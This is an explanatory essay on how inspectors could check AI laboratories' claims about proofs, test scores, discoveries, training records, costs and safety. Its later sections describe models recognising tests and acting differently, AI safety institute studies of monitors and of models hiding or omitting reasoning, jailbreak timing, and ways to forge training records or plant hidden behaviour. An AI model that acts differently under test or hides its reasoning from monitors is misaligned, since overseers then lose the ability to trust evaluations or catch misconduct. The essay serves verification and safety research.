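To check a proof, outsiders need the laboratory only to publish it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not yet published the proof and that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, had not seen it. OpenAI had certified the proof in Lean, which, according to Scientific American, "all but guarantees its correctness". But until a laboratory releases the file, outsiders must trust its statement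 that the check took place. Publishing the file would solve this problem, and a visit would be a poor substitute.

A proof check in Lean doesn't show whether a result is new, but a search of the published literature often does. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had actually found solutions that other people had already published, as *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) recounts. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public database of Erdős's problems, exposed the mistake within days. When an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures the following May, Bloom signed the companion paper, according to Live in the Future (2026).

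### Test scores

Laboratories usually describe a new model's abilities with scores on standard tests. Outsiders can run the same tests on a released model, but they often get different scores. Two older cases show how this happens.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI. At the time, no other model had passed 2 per cent. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, which gave outsiders an extra reason to want a separate test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10 per cent.

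Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 15 percentage points between OpenAI's result for o3 and Epoch AI's. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI 290, and for samples of that size the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. But the two tests had measured different things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in December, said that the released model was a different one, tuned by OpenAI for use in products. OpenAI had also let the December model do far more computing on each problem, and the two sets of problems differed. OpenAI's figure of 25 per cent was probably honest, since its December chart had also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but customers never got the system it described.

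Extra computing can raise a model's score simply by allowing more attempts. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving the rest. With one attempt at each problem, it scores 10 per cent on average. If it gets 16 attempts and needs only one success, it will solve about 97 per cent of the easier half (1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97), and its score will rise to about 49 per cent. Many of the hacking tests collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) count a single attempt, while one of OpenAI's allows 16. Allowing 16 may be fair for hacking, since an intruder knows at once which attempt got in, but it would be misleading for a mathematics problem if the user couldn't tell which answer was right.

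The other case involved a model that anybody could download. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, released Reflection 70B, which he called the best open model in the world. He had made it by further training Meta's Llama model. Within days, outside testers ran the weights and got scores well below those he had announced. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and offered some testers a private version over the internet, which scored higher. Some users then suspected that this service was passing their questions to another company's model. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data and ran the service, denied it. He later traced some of the inflated scores to an error in the scoring code.

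Testers could get a definite answer about the model whose weights they had downloaded, but not about the private service, because anyone who only sends questions and reads replies has to trust the host about which weights produced them. A visit has a modest but real use here, because visitors who load the weights and start the test themselves know what they are testing, just as the British knew their laser was pointing at T-3.

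### Models that few outsiders can use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves and that "what role humans played, isn't clear".

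Other critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI traced much of this disagreement to a mix-up over versions. Some of the tests had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version on 7 April. Some of the other tests were too easy to separate the two models, which both scored near the maximum.

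Epoch AI then combined about fifteen tests into one index. Most measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that has already been described to it. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). The intervals overlap slightly, but Mythos Preview also did much better on the newest and hardest tests. The public evidence therefore supports this half of Anthropic's claim, although hardly any of the people who assessed it could use the model.

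Part of that evidence came from a tester with special access, the British government's AI Security Institute. Its evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

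Three successes in ten is a rough measurement, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the AI Security Institute wrote that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. To remove that doubt, the institute needed a harder test; better access would not have helped, because it already had the model.

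The other half of Anthropic's claim, about *finding* flaws, is still unsettled. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. Mythos Preview may explain much of this rise, but spending on such searches had also jumped. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. But other AI tools had already searched curl, so this result is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would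 perform on software that nobody had examined closely.

In a fair comparison, Mythos Preview and an older model would get the same programs and the same budget, and experts would judge which of the reported flaws were real without knowing which model had reported them. Somebody with access could run this test from another country. A visit would give more assurance about which version was answering and whether the laboratory had changed any settings, which matters more for a model that nobody can download. Even with a visit, the test would show only what the model can do, so it couldn't confirm a claim that the model is safe, which concerns what the model won't do.

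### How a laboratory got its result

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents, which were copies of Claude, had found an unusual pattern of repeated sequences in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats lie around the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system used in gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

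Outsiders can look for the repeats in the viruses' DNA, but they cannot learn from it how much direction the scientists gave. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's statements, which are hard to reconcile. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only "the initial prompt and the lab work". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes a search by 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, "without human intervention", which ended with written reports for human reviewers. In the next phase, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Directing an analysis is more than writing a prompt and doing lab work, so the announcement is accurate only if the discovery was essentially complete when the search ended.

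Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on this information. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

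The match between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. Anyone who searches viral DNA for odd patterns near reverse transcriptases might come across these repeats, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told *The New York Times* that "many of us know about these systems". His remark makes an independent rediscovery more believable, though it also makes Anthropic's claim to a discovery less impressive. Mestre is more convincing about guidance, since Anthropic's technical report describes more of it than the announcement does. Bloom could expose the mistake about Erdős's problems by pointing to published papers, but the Copenhagen findings had not been published.

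Most of the evidence is in Anthropic's records. The initial prompt matters most, because a request to look for anything unusual in viral DNA gives much less guidance than a request to look for repeats beside a particular enzyme. For an earlier project, described in *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic published a link to the prompt, and outside laboratories made and tested the designs. An auditor of the enzyme search would also want to see any earlier prompts and abandoned searches. If the scientists had tried twenty prompts and reported only the one that worked, choosing that prompt would have been a form of guidance.

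Complete, timed transcripts of the 949 sessions would show whether anybody stepped in during the search. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 possible systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. The transcripts should also show why the agents kept this system, and the scientists' notes and messages should show who picked it from the 20.

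To check Mestre's worry about training, an auditor could search the training data for the team's unpublished wording, including its nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", and check the logs of who had opened users' conversations. Finding the nickname in data from before the team had used it in public would be strong evidence of a leak. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence against one, since the same idea could appear in other words. Anthropic keeps all these records, so the auditor would also have to consider whether anyone had removed something.

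Visitors could also give the same prompt and DNA data to the same version of Claude and run the search several times. Bot Mutiny reports that the original search used 215.6 million tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million, a search of that size would cost about $5,400, far less than training a large model. If the agents picked out the repeats in most of the new searches, Anthropic's account of a mostly unguided discovery would become much more believable. If they never did, the original search might have been lucky or had help.

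Repeating the search would not settle whether there was a leak, because the same weights would contain whatever Claude had learned in training. The visitors could try an older model, trained before the Copenhagen team began sharing its work. A success would count strongly against Mestre's suspicion, but a failure would be as hard to interpret as a failed copy of T-3, since the older model might be less capable.

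Part of the dispute is about what to call the finding, which a visit to the laboratory cannot settle. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises the view that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes from working out what it does.

Disputes over unpublished work are likely to recur. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning of a method that he and his colleague Levent Alpöge were using, but OpenAI denied this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the underlying worry is whether researchers can safely use the big laboratories' tools on their unpublished work. Only the company's messages and computer logs could show when its staff learned of the method, since the Lean proof doesn't record this. Checking claims about what a training run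 cost, or which data went into it, also requires internal records.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does a visit add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| A model has proved a theorem | The published Lean file, and a person to read the formal statement | No |
| A result is new | A search of the published literature | No, unless the earlier work was unpublished |
| A released model reaches a certain score | The exact version and settings, and an outside test | Very little if the weights are public; otherwise it can confirm which version answered |
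| A restricted model has an unusual ability | Access for outside testers, and a comparison at equal cost | Some: it can confirm the version and settings, but remote access may be enough |
| A model made a discovery with little human help | All the prompts, timed transcripts, notes on how people chose the result, and repeat searches | Yes, because the host holds the records and the exact version of the model |
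| A laboratory did not use somebody's unpublished work | Training data, access logs and staff messages | Yes, though finding nothing would not prove the claim |

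## Could inspectors confirm a training result by repeating it?

Inspectors could test a laboratory's records of how it trained a model by repeating the training and checking whether it produces the same model. For a leading model this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and even an honest laboratory would probably fail the test.

### Repeating the whole run

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. These figures are uncertain because xAI described the run only vaguely in public. Inspectors with 1,000 H100s would need about 28 years to repeat it.

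Newer runs have probably cost more. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the cost of the leading models' final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a similar run a year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.2 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this covers all the company's computing, not just one training run.

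Repeating a run would also be slow, because on the same number of chips it takes as long as the original. Training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, because beyond that a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. Inspectors who repeated a nine-month run would finish when the model was already old. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds that a government repeating every run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

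Money and time would not be enough for inspectors to reproduce a model exactly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, trained two small image classifiers, then trained them again from the same starting weights with the same images in the same order. They measured the distance between two models as the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. The repeat of the smaller classifier ended up 95.5 per cent as far from the original as a model trained independently from different starting weights. When they reset the repeat to the original's recorded weights before every step, the gap after each step was only about 0.1 per cent on the same scale.

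Tiny numerical differences made the two runs drift apart over 78,000 steps, because a small difference in one step changes the corrections to the weights in later steps. The runs could still have produced classifiers of similar accuracy. A full repeat can therefore support a laboratory's training recipe, much as Princeton's tokamak supported the Soviet design, but it cannot show that the recipe produced the particular weights the laboratory is selling.

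### Replaying segments

Restarting from a recorded checkpoint removes the drift that has built up before it. Inspectors can therefore learn more from replaying short segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, than from repeating the whole run. Put together from several proposals, the procedure would go like this:

1. Before training, the laboratory publishes fingerprints of its code, settings and data, including the order of the data. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
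2. During training, the laboratory saves checkpoints and publishes the hash of each one straight away. A checkpoint has to include more than the weights. In the training method that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, for example, each update also depends on a running total of earlier ones, and a replay without that total would go wrong immediately.
3. After training, the inspectors choose segments at random, by a method that the laboratory can neither predict nor influence.
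4. The laboratory hands over the data and the two checkpoints for each chosen segment, and the inspectors check them against the published hashes.
5. The inspectors replay each segment and measure how far their result is from the later checkpoint.
6. They also check both ends of the record. The starting weights should be random, or come from a model with a record of its own, and the last checkpoint should be the model that the laboratory made its claim about.

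Like the envelope that Randi taped to Benveniste's ceiling, the hashes prevent anyone from changing the record after learning what the inspectors will check. They do not show that the record was true when the laboratory made it, so the inspectors have to test that with the replay.

If 5 per cent of the segments in a 1,000-segment run were false, replaying 59 randomly chosen segments would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment. A segment is false if the recorded steps did not produce the recorded checkpoint. Each randomly chosen segment has a 0.95 probability of being genuine, so the probability that *n* replays miss every false one is about 0.95ⁿ, which is just under 5 per cent for 59 replays.

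Those 59 replays take 5.9 per cent of the computing in the original run. For Grok 4, that would be about 14.5 million chip-hours, or $29 million. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do the work in two months. This is expensive for an inspection but not absurd for a model that cost $490 million.

The number of segments inspectors need to replay depends on the share that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. For a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment, the number is roughly 3 divided by that share. If the laboratory saved 10,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000, each segment would be a tenth as long and 59 replays would take only 0.59 per cent of the original computing, but the laboratory would have to store ten times as much.

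Random choice is much worse at finding a rare fault. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, 59 replays will catch it 5.9 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would take 950 replays, nearly the whole run. With ten false segments, the inspectors would need about 260 replays for the same 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

One false segment can be enough to hide undeclared training. A laboratory could secretly train a model on data it didn't want to declare, and start a second, legitimate run for the record. Partway through the record, it would switch from the legitimate run's weights to the secret model's, then continue training on declared data. Researchers call this gluing, and every segment except the one containing the switch would replay correctly. A 5.9 per cent risk of exposure might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it is a weak basis for calling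 a result confirmed.

Jia and colleagues proposed checking the segments with the largest changes in the weights, because a switch between two models usually shows up as an unusually large change. Inspectors could calculate the size of every change from the checkpoints with little computing. But a laboratory that knows the rule can try to keep its false steps small, so it makes sense to check some segments that look suspicious and others chosen at random.

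### Why honest replays differ

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two 4s are added first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add enormous quantities of numbers by splitting them among many small processors, and the grouping can vary with the type of chip and its software. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee replays chosen intervals of a run, fixes the data, the settings and the random choices, and still has to allow for small differences between the results of an honest laboratory and an honest committee.

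The inspectors therefore need a tolerance. Jia and colleagues set it above the largest gap that honest replays produce and below the distance between two independently trained models. In their experiments, the gap was well below that distance even when they saved a checkpoint only once per pass through the data, or about every 390 steps. Engineers commonly save checkpoints that often anyway.

Choi and colleagues use a measure that also takes account of how far the weights moved during the segment:

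error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start, W₁ is the laboratory's checkpoint at the end, Ŵ is the inspectors' result, and the double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The error is 0 if the two results match perfectly, about 1.4 if they moved equally far from the start but at right angles to each other, and at most 2. Dividing by the size of the movement makes it harder for a laboratory to keep false steps within the tolerance by making them tiny.

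To set the tolerance, inspectors can replay the same segment several times and see how much the results vary. If they set it too tightly, they will accuse honest laboratories. A 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each segment becomes a 45 per cent chance of at least one over 59 segments, so they would have to repeat any failed segment before drawing conclusions. A loose tolerance lets some false segments through. If replay detects only 80 per cent of the false segments it covers, the inspectors need 74 replays instead of 59 to have the same chance of catching one when 5 per cent are false.

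Checking would be simpler if a replay could reproduce every digit. Inspectors could then compare the hash of their result with the hash of the laboratory's later checkpoint, and the laboratory wouldn't have to hand over the checkpoint itself. This looked far off in 2021. Jia and colleagues repeated the whole training run of their smaller classifier with settings meant to remove randomness, but the repeat was still 57 per cent as far from the original as an independently trained model was. The settings also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. On the larger classifier, they didn't reduce the gap.

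Engineers have since made progress, mostly with models answering questions rather than models in training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work that the company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025 on why a language model can give different answers to the same question even when its settings rule out random choice. The main cause was that chips process several users' questions in one batch, whose size changes the order of the additions. The company rewrote the relevant programs to keep the order fixed, and a small model then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent. *Detent* (2026) aims to give the same consistency at close to normal speed, including for models spread over several chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has also worked on making the training of its V4 model reproducible.

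Part of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Laboratories usually run one program to generate the attempts and another to update the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for each word. *Detent* lists four projects that have made the two sets of probabilities match exactly. An exact match would let inspectors check that a recorded attempt came from the recorded checkpoint. They would still need saved copies of any outside material the model used, such as web pages it looked up during a task.

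### Forged records

Jia and colleagues designed their method partly for disputes over stolen models. A thief who has the final weights but no record of the training must invent one. Jia's team argued that inventing a record would take at least as much computing as honest training, because working backwards from the final weights to a believable random start is harder than working forwards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts that by 2023 other researchers had shown it could take far less computing.

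Choi and colleagues describe two tricks that spared the forgers from working backwards step by step. One is to choose starting weights that are already close to the stolen model's but still pass the loose statistical test for randomness. The other is to alter the training data slightly, or put it in a special order, so that each step pushes the weights towards the stolen model's. A record made this way can pass a replay of all 1,000 segments because the recorded steps really do lead from one checkpoint to the next.

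Choi and colleagues propose that the laboratory should not freely choose its random seed, the number that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. They use a hash of the whole dataset as the seed, so changing a single document produces different starting weights and a completely different order. A forger who wants data that pushes the weights in a certain direction would have to choose that data before knowing what the weights will be when training reaches it. The laboratory can still add a small number of its own to the calculation to run several experiments on the same data, but it could only find a helpful seed by guessing.

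They also found a way to test every segment with little computing. A language model that has just trained on a piece of text predicts it better than similar text it was not trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a laboratory says it used certain documents between two checkpoints, the advantage on those documents should peak at the second checkpoint. Inspectors can test this by running the checkpoints on a sample of the documents, without any training. With a 1 per cent sample of the data, the tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original run.

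Choi and colleagues tried their methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. They then imitated several kinds of cheating:

- When they glued two runs together, the weights jumped at the join. The model after the join also showed no trace of the documents that it had supposedly trained on earlier.
- A cheat could hide the jump by inserting made-up checkpoints, each a blend of the two models. These failed the memory test because no training on the declared documents had produced them.
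- Secretly *adding* data to a segment did not affect the memory test, since inspectors cannot test documents they don't know about. But the weights moved further than usual, and a replay of the segment gave a different result. This worked both when they added 50 per cent more of the same kind of text and when they added 5 per cent of computer code.
- Secretly *leaving out* declared data did show up in the memory test, even when they left out only 5 per cent.

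The last test gives an upper limit on how much of the segment the laboratory skipped. Inspectors take a set of documents that the model never trained on, rank them by how much its advantage on each grew between the two checkpoints, and set a cutoff below which the lowest tenth fall. Skipped documents should behave like these unseen ones, so about 10 per cent of them will fall below the cutoff. If the laboratory skipped half the segment, at least 5 per cent of the segment's documents should fall there. If the inspectors find only 1 per cent, the laboratory can have skipped no more than about a tenth of the segment.

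These are good results, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models, up to a billion weights, but seemed to weaken towards the end of training. Choi and colleagues did not claim that their methods could stop every attack. A laboratory could probably add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught, and that may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Their protection against forged data also has a serious gap. It does not work for reinforcement learning, which laboratories now use heavily, because the model produces the data during training and nobody can fix the order in advance.

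*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends the approach to other kinds of computing and adds more conditions that an honest run should meet. For instance, a model's performance should improve with computing along the smooth curves that researchers have measured in other models, and the corrections from different parts of the data should not be suspiciously similar. These conditions make forgery harder, but an honest laboratory that has found a much better way to train could also fail them, which is a problem when that discovery is the claim in dispute.

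Replay also reproduces honest mistakes, and no defence against forgery will prevent this. If test questions slipped into the training data, the replayed segments will match perfectly even though the model's score is inflated. The inspectors could search the declared data for the test questions, but they would have to think of doing so.

### DeepSeek's training cost

In December 2024 DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. American companies were spending far more on their leading models, so some commentators suspected that DeepSeek was hiding chips.

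Outsiders can check part of this without a visit. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for any given token and, according to the report, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning operations into money:

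cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. For the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used, Denain and Wu take the H800's peak as 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for this sort of training. That gives between 1.7 and 4.0 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek's figure is near the middle of that range. The claim is therefore believable if the number of tokens is right. Anyone can download V3 and count its weights, but the number of tokens is DeepSeek's own figure.

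Visitors could have checked that number by replaying segments of the training run and timing them on H800s like DeepSeek's. If 59 random segments had matched the record and taken the recorded time, the visitors could have estimated the total for the whole run and seen whether it came to about 2.8 million GPU-hours. They could also have counted the chips. The report describes a cluster of 2,048, which would need 57 days, and the electricity and job logs should show a run of that length. But the replay would have depended on DeepSeek having kept its data and enough checkpoints. Without hashes published at the time, the visitors would also have found it hard to rule out a record put together later.

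Inspectors could check the price per hour against invoices. At the $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu use, the same chip-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Even the higher figure would not make V3 an expensive model.

The bigger uncertainty is what the figure leaves out. If engineers abandon a stretch of training and return to an earlier checkpoint, the final record may omit the abandoned stretch. DeepSeek reported no such rollbacks for V3, and complete job logs could support that. It also stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so people who quoted $5.6 million as the cost of *developing* V3 had misread it.

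Those experiments may well have cost more than the final run. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final training runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. If V3's share was in the same range, DeepSeek's total would have been about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover all the models each company released over about a year, and several of the inputs are themselves estimates. It also excludes salaries, which the earlier Epoch AI study put at 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, including experiments.

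A replay begins with the finished data, so it would also leave out the cost of producing that data. DeepSeek used output from its R1 line of reasoning models in the later training of V3. R1 itself started from V3's weights, and the $294,000 that DeepSeek later published as the cost of R1's training did not include the cost of making those weights. Training data can also come from other companies' models. Denain and Wu cite a statement from Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

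To find unreported experiments, inspectors would have to account for all of a company's chips over the whole period. The 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster could supply about 17.9 million chip-hours in a year, and the V3 run used 2.8 million of them. In the remaining ten months the cluster could have done more than five times as much work as the run itself, and inspectors who looked only at the V3 records would not learn how it was used during that time.

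Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this kind of accounting in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), with the aim of enforcing limits on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the company would have to show which declared run each snapshot came from, using records that the inspectors could replay on a sealed computer to protect trade secrets. Governments would also track chip sales so that a company could not secretly stockpile chips for undeclared work. In a dispute about costs, the snapshots would help reveal experiments that a company had forgotten or chosen not to report. They would be less useful for small experiments, which may never turn up in a sample, and for work on chips rented from someone outside the scheme.

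Even with a complete list of experiments, V3 would have no single correct cost. DeepSeek used lessons from V2 in building V3, and someone would have to decide how much of the earlier work to include. Differing definitions may have caused similar trouble over T-3's confinement time. The visitors and DeepSeek would need to agree before the visit on which cost to confirm.

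## Could inspectors confirm that a model is safe?

When the British measured T-3's temperature, everybody agreed on what temperature meant, and a physical law related it to the width of the scattered light's spectrum, so anyone who accepted the law and trusted the reading had to accept the temperature. AI researchers have no agreed definition of a safe model, and no law that relates a model's behaviour in a test to its later behaviour with customers. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, say better measuring tools are urgently needed.

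Inspectors can partly make up for this by checking for one particular safety property instead of safety in general. They can also use statistics to draw conclusions about the model's behaviour as a whole from a sample of it, provided the sample is fair.

### Writing down a safety property

Suppose a company claims that its coding agent, a model that writes and runs software for customers, respects its instructions. Inspectors could test this claim only if the company made it more specific. For example, the company could claim that version 5 of the agent, running with its usual safeguards, takes an action its instructions forbid in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks drawn at random from those customers gave it last month.

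A statement that a model is safe has to name the safeguards, because the same weights can go into different products. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Finding that Fable is safe would therefore not establish that Mythos is.

Before they see any results, the inspectors also need a written rule for what counts as a forbidden action. An agent might open a file that nobody mentioned, or finish the job using a password it came across. Two people can mark the same few hundred records separately to see how often they agree. If they often disagree, running more trials won't help.

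Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a property of roughly this kind. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case. The result is clear, but it covers one kind of behaviour in one setting and does not show how the same models would behave in other jobs, such as accounting.

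### What 10,000 clean trials show

Suppose the inspectors run the coding agent on 10,000 tasks and find no forbidden action. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that all 10,000 pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0003. The inspectors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails on no more than about one task in 3,300. To show with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean trials.

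| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would cause in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate might be zero. But a model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37 per cent chance of passing 10,000 trials without a failure, and it would fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure, since 100,000 deleted files would be a nuisance but one set of working instructions for a nerve agent could be a disaster.

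Judging the trials is harder than paying for them. At an assumed $1 each, three million trials would cost about a tenth as much as replaying 59 segments of Grok 4's training. But a person who reads 100 records a day would need 30,000 working days to judge them all, so other AI models would have to do most of the reading. If the judge misses one failure in five, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 trials with no detected failures rises from 0.03 to nearly 0.04 per cent.

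The trials must also be independent. If the inspectors write 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 10,000 trials but only 100 situations. A model that always fails in 2 per cent of such situations would have a 13 per cent chance of passing them all.

A more serious weakness is that the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. A situation that comes up once in 100,000 uses might make the model fail half the time. A random sample of 10,000 uses would have about a 90 per cent chance of not including that situation, yet the model would fail 5,000 times in a billion uses. Conditions can also change after the test, when customers find new uses for the model or connect it to new tools.

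A low failure rate in ordinary use is little evidence of how a model will respond to people who want it to misbehave, because they are not a random sample of users. Testers can instead measure how much effort it takes to break the safeguards. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's experts needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours, about 40 times as long, for a later generation. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time experts need is a useful measure, but it gives no guarantee against a more skilled person.

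### When a model recognises a test

A language model may detect signs in the text of a test that the situation is artificial. If it then behaves differently, inspectors will learn little from the test about how it behaves in use. The 1969 measurements on T-3 did not have this problem, because a plasma cannot recognise a test, and its electrons would have scattered the laser light in the same way whoever owned the laser.

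cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two things that are easy to run together. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. Evaluation invariance is how far it behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Inspectors could safely test a model that recognised every test, as long as its behaviour didn't change.

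It is becoming common for models to recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI has reported that its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The highest figure for this comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). They used AISI's tests of unreleased models to study how easily a monitor, often another AI model, could catch an agent doing something it shouldn't. A monitor can read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both.

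A summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the design and results of several of the tests:

- AISI set models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning has less to go on if the model can do without it.
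- AISI told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models managed this better than older ones, but they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.
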